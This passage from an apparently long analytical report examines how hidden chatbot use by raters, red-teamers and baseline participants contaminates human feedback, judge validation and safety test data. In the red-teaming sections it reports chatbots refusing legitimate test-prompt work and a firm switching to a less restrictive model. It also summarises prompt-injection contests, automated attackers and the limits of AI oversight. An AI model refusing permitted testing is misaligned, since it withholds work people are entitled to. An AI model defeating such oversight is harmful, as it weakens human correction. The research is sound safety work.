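With Jain's figures and a c of 0.5, the 1.6-point gain falls to 0.8 points. With a c of 1, the gain disappears, and the lab has paid people for verdicts it already had. Some of the gain would remain if people used another company's chatbot and it made different mistakes, but leading models share many of their mistakes.

Hidden AI help can contaminate test data without the developer noticing. Schroeder and colleagues could tell that GPT-4's score of 0.79 was inflated because they also had labels from people who had worked without AI help. A developer whose raters secretly consult the model being tested would see only the inflated score, with no unassisted labels to compare it with.

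These experiments overstate the danger in one respect, because every assisted rater saw suggestions on every item, all from one model. Covert use involves only some raters and some items, and probably several chatbots, so the labels would shift much less at a low c. But raters who copy without reading could shift each contaminated label more, and no study has measured the net effect.

### Allowing and recording use, or banning it

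The case for a ban is strongest when a lab needs independent answers. If the lab wants to know how people react to a reply, or will use the labels as the answer key for testing a model, a model's suggestion can spoil the data even when the rater considers it carefully. A ban is also easy to write into a contract, and it has some effect. In the EPFL researchers' experiment on Prolific, model use fell when they told workers not to use a model and made copying harder.

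In the same experiment, some workers used a model despite the ban, and most of those the researchers identified didn't admit it. Some contractors on OpenAI projects likewise used AI even though they risked dismissal. A ban may lower c, but it also gives raters a reason to hide their remaining AI use, which makes c harder to estimate.

Suppose a ban on AI help leaves c, the share of AI-assisted labels, at 0.15, while permission raises it to 0.40 but every assisted label is marked. Out of 1,000 labels, the ban yields 850 independent ones mixed with 150 assisted ones that nobody can identify. Permission yields 600 independent labels that the lab can pick out. For an answer key, the 600 may well be more useful. For training a reward model, where many labels are averaged, the 850 might be better unless the chatbot has a strong bias.

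The 600 are flawed too, because raters will mostly have asked for help with hard comparisons and left the easy ones unassisted. The lab can avoid this by deciding at random which comparisons come with help. If raters choose the flattering answer 50% of the time without help and 62% with it, the assistant shifts the labels by 12 percentage points, and the lab can correct for that or replace the assistant. Some raters will still use their own chatbots in the unassisted half, which makes the measured shift smaller than the real one.

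Logs record that a rater opened the assistant, but not whether its answer changed the rater's mind. *Offloading Score* (2026), which measures how far people rely on AI for programming work, found almost no correlation (−0.01) between the number of times people used the AI and their experimental condition. A measure based on what people did at each step had a correlation of 0.37 with the condition. A lab that only counts how often raters open the assistant could therefore badly misjudge their reliance on it.

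A more direct way to estimate how closely raters check AI help is to plant errors in it and measure the share they accept. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos with help from a panel of three model agents. The researchers changed 26 of the AI's judgments by at least two points, choosing errors that the experts could catch by watching the video, and told the experts to "verify, don't copy". A lab can't plant errors when raters use a chatbot it doesn't control.

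The experts in *EduPanel* also scored the videos before seeing any AI output, and the researchers kept those scores as an AI-free reference. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels what people's remarks reveal about them, likewise showed annotators the model's answer only after they had recorded their own. The model identified clues they had missed, such as an Italian speaker's remark that something "doesn't look vegetarian", which hints that the speaker is vegetarian. Recording the human answer first preserves an independent judgment and still lets the rater correct an oversight. It takes extra time, and it fails if the rater secretly consults a chatbot before giving that first answer.

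The best policy depends on the kind of label. When raters can check an answer or only have to apply a style guide, allowing AI help and recording it seems better than a ban that many will ignore. Liu's results support this for objective preferences, and Jain's suggest offering sources before verdicts. For opinions and answer keys, the lab should ask for an unassisted answer first and do what it can to enforce that. Offering help later may make this rule easier to follow, because raters know that a mistake in their first answer won't be final.

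This choice also affects raters, many of whom find AI help useful. Those who work in a second language may depend on it for translation. If a lab enforces a ban by looking for signs of AI style, honest raters could lose work because of how they write, with little chance to prove they followed the rules. A log could protect them, but if it recorded their working habits in detail, an employer could also use it to set quotas or choose whom to drop. Raters would have good reason to disclose AI use only if the lab promised not to punish or underpay them for it.

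In both Schroeder's and Jain's experiments, annotators spent longer on each item when they had AI help. If a lab paid by the item and added a similar assistant, its raters would earn less per hour unless it also raised the rate, and they would have another reason to use a faster chatbot of their own.

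## Whether a human label is still needed when the model judges better

On many tasks, language models now judge answers more accurately than the raters a lab can easily hire, so a rater who secretly copies a good chatbot may improve the labels. The argument that copying still weakens human oversight of AI has four premises:

1. Labs collect human feedback because it can correct the model.
2. Feedback can correct the model only where it is independent of the model.
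3. A verdict copied from a model is not independent.
4. The lab counts the copied verdict as if it were.

The argument holds even if the model is the better judge, as long as people are right on some of the items it gets wrong.

### Can people still correct the model?

Coyne reports that in early studies, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the approach behind Constitutional AI, did about as well as RLHF on benchmarks, or better. Models also seemed to make much the same choices as people. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers with those of 58 people, mostly graduate students. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, compared with 81% between two people. People who were shown a GPT-4 verdict that differed from their own called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their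 choice in 34%.

Models have often done better than crowd workers on labelling tasks with a right answer. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) cites an earlier study in which ChatGPT labelled the topic and stance of texts more accurately than crowd workers and trained annotators, at about a thirtieth of Mechanical Turk's cost. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) reviews similar results but notes that models have done worse on subjective tasks such as recognising hate speech and sarcasm. Jain and colleagues' AI fact-checker also outperformed the majority verdict of human raters.

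Average accuracy doesn't show whether people can correct the model, because the two may fail on different items. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured this directly. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 items, which included factual questions, risky plans by AI agents and possible deception by a model. The majority of three raters was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. Someone who always knew which of the two to trust would be right

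65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%

of the time. People's corrections were relatively common on the deception items, which matter a great deal for oversight.

That 12.7% is probably higher than on ordinary tasks, because the researchers chose datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. Using the corrections is also difficult. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with models. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the combined verdicts were on average 0.3 points less accurate than the better of the two sources alone. People correctly judge some items that the model gets wrong, but labs can't yet reliably tell which human verdicts to believe.

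Questions of value are different because they have no answer key that could show the model to be the better judge. A model that checks facts very well may still not know whether a particular person would want a list of tips after a death in the family. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a model saw some of a person's choices between pairs of descriptions and predicted the others. It was right 61.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the paper concludes that this is too low to replace human evaluation. Models may predict an average preference much better than an individual one, but people still have no say when a model's prediction replaces their label.

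People could have that say without labelling thousands of answers. Coyne describes Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative outside group writes the principles and a model applies them. This is a good objection to the idea that values can enter only through labels. But someone still has to check whether the model applies the principles as the group meant them, and the group's members are in the best position to judge. That check would need human labels, though far fewer than training the model would.

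### Does the correction have to be independent?

A label that always matches the model's verdict can never correct it. If raters copy a share c of their verdicts from the model they are meant to correct, the share of items on which they can correct it falls to

(1 − c) × 12.7%

When c is 0.2, this is 10.2%. The labels' accuracy rises from 62.5% to 63.1%, because Sonnet is right a little more often than people are. A lab that tracked only accuracy would see an improvement, even though its raters would catch a fifth fewer of the model's mistakes.

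The pattern was similar when raters were allowed help from a model. When Shi and colleagues showed raters three possible answers from Sonnet, overall accuracy hardly changed, but accuracy on the items Sonnet got wrong was 20.6%, compared with 36.7% for raters without help. The researchers did not design this as a controlled comparison, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

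A more fundamental objection is that human labels are such weak evidence of people's values that there is little independent judgment to protect. Ghafouri and colleagues make the best case for this. They searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for raters who had judged the same or similar items more than once. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the chatbot offers to help, three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. A PluriHarms rater gave a harm score of 100 to one wording of a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

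To see whether such inconsistency affects the final labels, they measured how much each rater's harm scores varied within a theme, compared with random groups of the same rater's scores. They then simulated panels of five raters who decided by majority whether a prompt was harmful. Excluding the more inconsistent raters changed the verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The consistent half also gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Random errors would not produce such a gap, so collecting more labels from the same mix of raters would not remove it.

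Part of the result may come from how Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency. Prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harmfulness, so a rater who carefully separates mild prompts from serious ones will give varied scores and may look inconsistent, while one who finds them all very harmful will look consistent. Narrowing the pool of raters also itself changes some verdicts. Panels drawn only from the consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the inconsistent half reversed it on 11. The researchers leave open whether filtering raters this way would produce a better reward model.

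Even if the objection is largely right, copying makes the problem worse. Raters with no real opinion tend to disagree with themselves and with one another, so the lab can tell that the question may be a poor one. If they copy a chatbot, they appear to have a firm opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing raters 5–8% of items twice, which they estimate would add about $250 to a $5,000 budget. A rater who asks a chatbot both times might well pass this test, because the chatbot will often give the same answer. Wu's choice-blindness experiment also suggests that many human preferences are weak, but a model's preference doesn't measure a stronger human one.

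### Verdicts copied from another company's model

Raters may copy a different model from the one being trained. If a lab is training Gemini and its raters copy Claude, their labels can still correct some of Gemini's mistakes. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of Claude Sonnet and Gemini, and only 0.41 between the errors of people and a model. On their test items, someone who picked the right answer whenever either model gave it would be right 74.9% of the time, compared with 78.1–79.1% when choosing between people's answers and those of either model.

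The third premise is therefore too strong. A verdict from a rival's model is partly independent, though less so than a person's. The difference may be larger than measured, because the raters came from Prolific, and any who secretly used a chatbot would have made human errors look more like a model's.

### Hidden and declared AI feedback

The fourth premise holds for ordinary preference training, which gives every label the same weight no matter who made the choice. A lab could give less weight to copied labels, but only if it could identify them.

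The main difference between covert copying and declared AI feedback is that a lab can audit and correct declared feedback. It can run the judge again with the answers in reverse order, test it on cases with known answers, or replace every label after finding a fault. It can do none of this if it doesn't know the labels came from a model, even if the verdicts are identical.

The lab also pays too much. At $1 a label and with c at 0.2, each verdict that a person really made costs

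$1 / (1 − 0.2) = $1.25

The other 20 cents in every dollar buys model output worth less than a cent per label. The lab may lose more by planning its future work badly. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes HyPER, a method that predicts how well reward models would perform if trained on different mixtures of human and AI labels, and uses the predictions to decide which comparisons to send to people. If some of the human labels behind those predictions were copied from a model, people will appear to add little that a model doesn't, and the lab may send them fewer comparisons than it should.

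Accountability also suffers. Coyne uses "misattribution" for cases in which a company's public account of its training doesn't match what happened. A company might say it deferred to a representative group of raters, and so appear less responsible for the result, while keeping most of the control itself. Covert copying can make such a statement false even if the company believes it.

### Circular validation of LLM judges

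Labs usually test an LLM judge by measuring how often it agrees with gold labels. Suppose that a judge agrees with people's own verdicts 70% of the time. Without the lab's knowledge, 40% of the gold labels come from a chatbot that agrees with the judge 95% of the time. The measured agreement is then

0.6 × 0.70 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.80

and the judge appears to make a third fewer mistakes than it does. The calculation assumes that the raters copied on typical items. If they copied mostly on hard ones, where the judge would otherwise have agreed with people less often, the test would be even more misleading.

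An agreement rate of 95% between models is realistic for clear-cut cases. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* found that GPT-4 agreed with GPT-3.5 94% of the time and with Claude 95%, but with people only 87%. These figures exclude ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. With those included, GPT-4 agreed with each of the other models 66% of the time and with people 64%, so the inflation would be much smaller on comparisons where ties and inconsistent verdicts are common.

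Circular validation can also lead a lab to choose the wrong judge. Suppose a second judge agrees with people 75% of the time, and so is better than the first, but agrees with the raters' chatbot only 78% of the time. It would score

0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.78 = 0.76

and lose to the first judge's 0.80. The lab would then use the worse judge to grade all its later models.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) provides a real case and discloses the circularity. Human experts scored 15 of the 54 code directories in its reference set, and a model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39. At the agreement rates in the first example, this mixture would make a true agreement of 70% appear to be 88%. Because the paper says where its labels came from, readers know that its agreement figures mostly compare one model with another, whereas readers of a contaminated dataset get no such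 warning.

Asking people to approve a model's proposed labels doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to over-rely on the model. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) warns that the errors compound if a lab then uses the approved labels to calibrate a judge. It favours leaving the central judgment to people and giving the model the narrower task of recognising statements with the same meaning across many answers.

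Clean labels don't guarantee a sound test either. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) considers items on which people reasonably disagree and no single label is correct. It finds that the usual methods can select judges that perform up to 34% worse than those chosen by alternative methods.

Contaminated labels might lead a lab to conclude that it no longer needs human annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) offers a statistical test for whether a model can replace them. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the model agree with the rest. According to the paper, a model can pass if the annotators it is compared with are weak. It could also pass if the remaining annotators copied their answers from a similar model.

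### How much clean human data a check needs

A lab that uses human labels only to check a model can manage with far fewer than it needs for training. The most direct approach is prediction-powered inference, which combines a judge's verdicts on many items with human labels for a small random sample of them. In its simplest form, the estimate is

judge's average on all items + (people's average − judge's average) on the sample

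Suppose a judge labels 80% of 10,000 replies as kind. In the sample that people also labeled, the judge labels 82% as kind and people label 70%. Subtracting the 12-point difference from 80% gives an estimate of 68% for the whole set. The human labels measure the judge's bias, so the correction can remove it from the estimate.

The correction is still needed when the judge agrees well with people. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that, for many common measures, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because when a judge has little random error, even a small bias looks like a statistically significant difference.

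How many human labels the lab needs depends on how well the judge predicts them. Let R² be the share of the variation in people's ratings that the judge's ratings predict. If the lab would need n* human ratings without a judge, and has judge ratings for N items, a formula from Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, can be rearranged to give the number of human ratings it still needs:

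n = (1 − R²) / (1/n* − R²/N)

If n* is 200, N is 2,000 and R² is 0.70, the lab needs 65 human labels (n). More judge ratings would reduce that only slightly, because n can't fall below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here. If R² is zero, the lab needs all 200. Arawjo suggests using at least 15 human labels, and considers a judge worthwhile only if R² is 0.4 or more.

A sample of 200 ratings estimates a share near one half only to within about 7 percentage points. For a margin of 2 points, n* would be about 2,400, and the lab would need 720 human ratings even with unlimited judge ratings. It would also need a separate sample for each topic or group it wanted to measure with the same precision.

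The savings are smaller when the model under test is as good as the judge or better, which is often the case for a new frontier model. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proved that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction of this kind can reduce the number of trusted labels by more than half. In the example, the lab would need at least 100 human ratings instead of 65. The savings in the paper's experiments were smaller still.

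Labs can save some effort by asking people mainly about items where the judge predicts human ratings poorly. In one of Kim's examples, R² is 0.8 for half of 1,000 items and 0.3 for the other half. The most efficient design uses 33 human ratings from the first half and 61 from the second. The advantage over sampling evenly is at most about 13% in the cases Kim examined.

All these methods depend on sound human labels, so contamination does particular harm in a small sample. Suppose raters copy 40% of the sample's labels from the judge. The copied labels match the judge's, so the measured correction shrinks from −12 to −7.2 points, and the estimate rises from 68% to 72.8%. Copying also makes the judge look better at predicting people, which would give the lab more confidence in the more biased estimate. If human and judge ratings have the same average and spread, the measured R² rises from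 0.70 to 0.81, and the formula gives a sample size of 41 human ratings instead of 65. Only about 25 of those 41 would be genuine.

A small sample is also easier to protect from contamination. At ten dollars each, 65 ratings cost $650, so a lab could afford to pay raters several times the usual rate and supervise them as they work. Doing the same for 100,000 training labels would be far harder.

Training on a mixture of trusted and AI labels takes many more trusted labels than estimating a single average does, because the lab has to correct a whole pattern of preferences. In *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) adapted DPO for this purpose. Their method calculates the training loss from the AI labels, uses the trusted items to estimate how much the AI labels distort it, and subtracts that distortion. They tested it on a model that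 completes film reviews, with 40% of the AI labels flipped at random and trusted labels for a fifth of the items.

| Labels used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Trusted and AI labels, treated alike | 83.9% |
| Trusted and AI labels, with the correction | 93.3% |
| Trusted labels for every item | 96.1% |

The correction recovered most of the loss. But random flips are easier to handle than a chatbot's consistent bias, and the trusted labels came from GPT-4o mini in place of people. The experiment therefore supports the statistical method but doesn't show how many labels from real people a lab would need.

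Small random samples also tend to miss rare failures. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, expects human oversight of every action by a powerful model to be too expensive, and proposes delegating most of it to cheaper AI judges. It warns that limited human oversight may prevent harm in the average case but miss rare, serious failures. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 answers, a random sample of 65 answers has a 94% chance of containing no examples. A lab would need about 3,000 clean labels for a 95% chance of seeing even one, so labs also pay people to look for such failures deliberately.

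## Adversarial test prompts that people were meant to write

In human red teaming, people try to make a model misbehave. Developers use the results to train later versions to respond better and to show how safe the model is. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, notes that people can do all of this work themselves or supplement it with automated tools. If contributors secretly have a chatbot write their prompts, the developer may report the exercise as human testing when part of it was automated.

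### Anthropic's 2022 collection

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a public dataset of 38,961 attacks on Anthropic's models. The attacks came from 324 crowd workers in the United States, a group of 307 recruited mainly through Mechanical Turk and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. Mechanical Turk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations. The instructions included a few example topics and a request to be creative, but no definition of "harmful".

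At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Anthropic used these choices as preference labels to train a reward model. The same person supplied both the prompt and the label, so a worker using a chatbot in a similar project today could contaminate both. Workers rated about 35% of their own attacks as successful. Three reviewers also judged a sample of the conversations. Even after the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, agreement among the reviewers and the original worker was only 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

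The paper appeared before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the dataset is a good record of what paid workers produce without a chatbot. Even so, about 50 people wrote some 80% of the attacks, and some of them filled in the same template repeatedly because faster work earned more. Nobody tried to get the models to write harmful code, although the models had been trained partly on code. Anthropic's staff also found a type of attack that worked but was missing from the dataset. Narrow or repetitive prompts in a newer dataset therefore don't prove that contributors used AI.

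### What a claim of few failures assumes

Developers sometimes report that many hours of human testing found few failures. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives such figures for a public contest. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to manipulate 13 models through material the models read while working. The attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

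A low success rate per attempt can hide many weaknesses. Against Claude Opus 4.5, at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios. Successes also kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of failures to find. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use, because effort was uneven and participants could see more than a real attacker usually would.

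A failure is real no matter who wrote the prompt, and the developer can try to reproduce it. But a lack of failures is evidence only about the kinds of prompt that testers tried. Model-written prompts weaken three assumptions that a developer needs to conclude that the model will seldom fail when people use it: that the testers tried what people would try, that they differed from one another, and that they didn't share the model's blind spots.

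Coverage suffers if a chatbot doesn't think of something that people would. Suppose one human-written prompt in 1,000 would expose a certain failure and no chatbot-written prompt would. If a chatbot wrote a share c of n prompts, the chance that the test misses the failure is

(1 − 0.001)^(n × (1 − c))

With 3,000 prompts, this is 5% if people wrote them all and 17% if c is 0.4.

A contributor who asks a chatbot for test prompts also writes new instructions for it, so the instructions the developer publishes no longer describe how the prompts were produced. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, then had a model carry out 22,500 attacks under 45 sets of instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named the risk either very broadly or very precisely than when they fell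 in between. Including examples was associated with higher success, and defining harm with lower success. Feffer and colleagues call results uninterpretable if the instructions aren't disclosed.

The number of contributors can also give a false impression of variety. One way to measure concentration is the effective number of contributors,

1 / (sum of the squared shares)

which equals the headcount if everyone writes the same amount. If 50 of Anthropic's workers wrote 80% of the attacks in equal parts and the other 274 wrote the rest, the 324 workers would be equivalent to 77. If a single chatbot then supplied 40% of such a dataset, the number would fall to about 6. This exaggerates the loss, because people would ask the chatbot for different things. But individual contributors can matter a great deal. In Dziemian's contest, one participant wrote all 63 prompts in a group of near-identical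 attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

Blind spots are a concern mainly if contributors consult the model under test or a closely related one. A model may fail on a request because it doesn't recognise the request as harmful, and it is then unlikely to suggest that request when asked for harmful ones. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026), for example, asked ChatGPT and Gemini for requests likely to trigger a refusal. This suits a study of refusals, but a safety test built the same way would mostly contain requests that models already recognise as harmful.

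### When the chatbot refuses to help

Chatbots may refuse to write the most serious test prompts, which could leave too few of them in the dataset. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who helped develop an automated tester at the security firm Dreadnode, describes such refusals in Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*. The model running the tester sometimes treated legitimate testing as a harmful request. Leading models with strong safety training declined to help with subjects such as self-harm and chemical or biological weapons. Dreadnode therefore used Kimi 2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to test one of Meta's models.

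The effect on a dataset depends on what contributors do after a refusal. Suppose 5% of prompts would normally concern the most serious harms, contributors turn to a chatbot for a share c of them, and the chatbot refuses a fraction f of those requests. If contributors then switch to a milder subject, the serious share becomes

5% × (1 − c × f)

With c at 0.4 and f at 0.9, the share falls from 5% to 3.2%, or from 500 prompts in 10,000 to 320. If contributors instead write the refused prompts themselves, all 500 remain and people will have written 96% of them. Refusals would then make the serious categories the least contaminated part of the dataset.

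No published study appears to have measured how refusals change the mix of prompts in supposedly human datasets. The closest figures come from a project that used models openly. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) had four language models write variations on 1,000 human prompts for testing image generators. They planned 28,000 variations but got 27,650, because the models sometimes refused the most sensitive ones. The loss was 1.25% overall but could be as high as 5% in one category of harm, since the human prompts were evenly divided among four. Refusals were a bigger obstacle when the models had no human prompt to work from, so the researchers settled for 1,050 prompts written that way.

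Models don't always refuse to help write harmful test prompts. The requests that ChatGPT and Gemini wrote for the refusal study included 100 about violence, illegal activity or dangerous content. But these were plain requests from older models, and a model may readily refuse to answer the kind of request it is willing to write.

A shortage of prompts on serious subjects can't by itself show that a chatbot refused to write them, because people avoid these subjects too. Anthropic told its workers to choose topics within their own tolerance for risk. In a sample of their attacks, child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the less common subjects. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) studied 11 human red-teamers and found that they were more reluctant to escalate harmful content when they wrote in the first person as an invented character. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) found that earlier safety datasets underrepresented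 categories such as self-harm.

Developers who use models openly can at least record refusals and fill the gaps. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) repairs failed generations rather than silently dropping the prompts, which would leave what it calls a "coverage gap". When people use a model covertly, the developer never learns that it refused.

### Human and automated testers compared

In declared automated red teaming, the developer openly uses software, often a language model, to attack the model under test. Several studies have compared this with human testing, and automated attacks usually have the higher success rate.

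*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a site where Dreadnode sets security challenges. Users solved 76.9% of the challenges they attempted when they relied entirely on automation, 63.1% when they combined automated and manual work, and 47.6% when they worked by hand. Users chose their own methods, so those who automated may have been more skilled or persistent. On some challenges that called for creative reasoning, manual users who succeeded did so about five times faster.

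The site's logs did not record who had used automation, so Mulla and colleagues inferred it from signs such as the timing and number of attempts. Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o helped to classify the sessions, but Claude labelled 580 as automated and GPT-4o labelled 881. Someone who pasted in prompts from a chatbot one at a time would probably have counted as a manual user, so the 47.6% may include some model-written work.

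OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports a much larger gap for GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack other models. With GPT-5.1 as the target, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of a set of scenarios from Dziemian's contest, compared with 13% for people. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues' *GPT-Red* (2026) adds that GPT-5.5, which had no such training, did about as well as people when it couldn't try its attacks on the target first, and much better when it could. Most of GPT-Red's advantage thus seems to come from training and practice on the target, neither of which a contributor gets by asking a chatbot for a prompt.

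GPT-5.5 matched people while attacking a model from its own family, which is also some evidence against the worry about blind spots. But the contest specified each scenario and the harmful action to aim for, so the comparison measures how well testers reach a given goal, while blind spots affect which goals they think of. Wallace and colleagues similarly note that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red did not consider. Outside testers of GPT-4o's speech feature, for instance, found that it sometimes imitated the user's voice.

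Success rates for people and machines are hard to compare. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that open contests attract many beginners, who lower the human average, and that some participants may submit attempts by script. Automated attempts also cost far less, so an automated tester with a lower success rate per attempt may still find more failures for the same money.

### Variety of prompts and failures

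Attackers can keep succeeding while their prompts become less varied. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), an automated attacker adapted over 12 rounds, and its prompts for the same goal became 37–39% less spread out while its success stayed above the starting level. The loss of variety was smaller when the comparison used prompts of similar length. The experiment also stopped once variety had fallen far enough to meet a set criterion, which could make the decline look larger than it would at a fixed stopping point. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained against one model settled on a narrow range of strategies, and that training against several models made the attackers more varied.

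Quaye and colleagues compared human prompts with prompts written by models that had seen a human prompt, a description of a strategy that people had used, or both. The table gives the share of resulting images that each of three automatic checks flagged as unsafe and the number of different places named in the prompts.

| Source of the prompts | Nudity detector | Sexual-content filter | General safety check | Places named |
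|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 15% | 18% | 58 |
| Models shown a human prompt | 40% | 3% | 17% | 186 |
| Models shown a human strategy | 51% | 2% | 12% | 130 |
| Models shown both | 31% | 36% | 12% | 535 |

The ranking depends on the check. Models that saw only a strategy did best on the nudity detector and worst on the sexual-content filter, although both look for similar material, so the checks may be unreliable. The large number of places in the last row is less impressive because that set had about 28 times as many prompts as the human one. Models that saw only a strategy named more than twice as many places as people did in a set of almost the same size, but one of the strategies was to vary the location. The study shows that models can add variety on request, but it provides less evidence about whether they discover new kinds of failure.

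Some developers ask models to write as invented users, hoping to get more varied prompts. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) found that characters with red-teaming expertise raised the success rate by about 45% over an existing automated method and increased variety. Characters based on ordinary users increased variety but lowered the success rate. According to the paper, the characters can be stereotypical and are far from real people's experience.

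### The case for letting testers use models

Testers who want to find as many failures as possible should probably use models. Dreadnode's system let one operator run 674 attacks in about three hours. In *AutoRedTeamer* (2025), an automated system succeeded 78% of the time with attacks it had devised and 75% with attacks that people had developed, and did better with both. Automation also spares people from reading and writing disturbing material. A prompt that exposes a failure is useful as training data whoever wrote it, and OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

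Human prompts can also become too easy. GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a set that people had written for Dziemian's contest, but its resistance rate ranged from just over 50% to 89% on harder attacks held back from its training. A developer who tested with only the human set would have reported no failures. But people wrote that fixed set against earlier models, and they might have found new attacks if they had been able to try.

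Another argument is that real attackers also use chatbots, so a test without model-written prompts would be unrealistic. This is a good reason to include such prompts when the concern is deliberate misuse, but a weaker one when the concern is ordinary users, who may cause harm by accident with requests that look innocent. It also supports open use of chatbots by prompt writers more than covert use, because a developer has to know how much of the test represents each kind of attacker.

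People still have advantages that success rates may not measure. Dheekonda said that skilled people outperform Dreadnode's system where there are few earlier attacks to draw on, though nobody had formally compared the two. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) warns that automation could limit testers' chances to develop such skills. Red teams also need people to decide what counts as a failure. At one public red-teaming event described by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges spent the whole weekend evaluating reports by hand.

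### When nobody knows who wrote the prompts

The origin of a prompt can become harder to trace each time someone reuses it. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 practitioners, ten of whom reused existing datasets in their red-teaming research. One built datasets by mixing human and model-written prompts. If a later user receives such a mixture without a label for each prompt, someone could describe a test built from it as human-written, even if the dataset's creator had disclosed the model output.

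A dataset of unknown origin can still reveal failures and show whether a new version of a model handles the same prompts better than the last one. But it can't support a claim about what people would fail to find. It also can't show whether people or machines make better testers, since a chatbot may have written some of the successful prompts credited to people.

A developer who needs to make such claims could have one group of contributors work under supervision without a model and give another group a model whose use is logged. Both groups would get the same time and instructions, and the developer could count the distinct kinds of failure each group finds. Failures found only by the unassisted group would show what a test misses when all its contributors use a chatbot.

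## Human performance baselines when participants may use AI

If some participants in a human baseline test secretly ask a chatbot for answers, the baseline partly measures the chatbot. This usually makes a strong model's lead over people look smaller than it is, whereas contaminated gold labels tend to inflate the score of the judge that a lab is testing.

### Three baselines with one name

Researchers use the term "human baseline" for at least three quantities, which differ in what participants may consult.

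| Baseline | What participants may use | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | Their own knowledge and reasoning | Does the model know or reason as well as people do? |
| Ordinary tools | Search engines, reference works and specialist software, but no generative AI | How does the model compare with the way people work without AI? |
| AI-assisted | The same tools and current AI | Does a person still add anything to the model? |

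Suppose the test consists of questions on tax law. Accountants who answer from memory provide the unaided baseline, which suits a claim about how much the model knows. An employer that wants to know what would change if it bought the model should compare it with accountants using their usual databases. If the accountants already use a chatbot, the employer needs to know whether the model alone does as well as an accountant and a chatbot together. A model could easily beat accountants working from memory but lose to accountants using AI.

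In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) distinguish ordinary tools from AI with unusual care. Five researchers reran the code behind 20 published papers to check whether it produced the reported results. They used an AI coding agent in half of their 50 sessions. In the other half, they could use Google and the programming forum Stack Overflow, but not ChatGPT, Copilot or the AI summaries in search results. A rule that simply allows "internet access" no longer separates the two conditions, because an ordinary search may return an AI-written answer.

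Sessions without AI lasted 2.11 times as long as those with AI. That is probably an underestimate, since five of the 25 sessions without AI reached the three-hour limit and none of the AI sessions did. The participants, five people with master's degrees in data science, were also authors of the paper. That gave them good reason to follow their own rule, but they can't represent researchers in general.

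### How hidden use changes a score

Let H be people's average score under the rules of the test and A the model's score. If participants copy a share c of their answers from that model, on a random selection of questions, their observed score is

(1 − c)H + cA

and the gap between the model and people appears to be

A − [(1 − c)H + cA] = (1 − c)(A − H)

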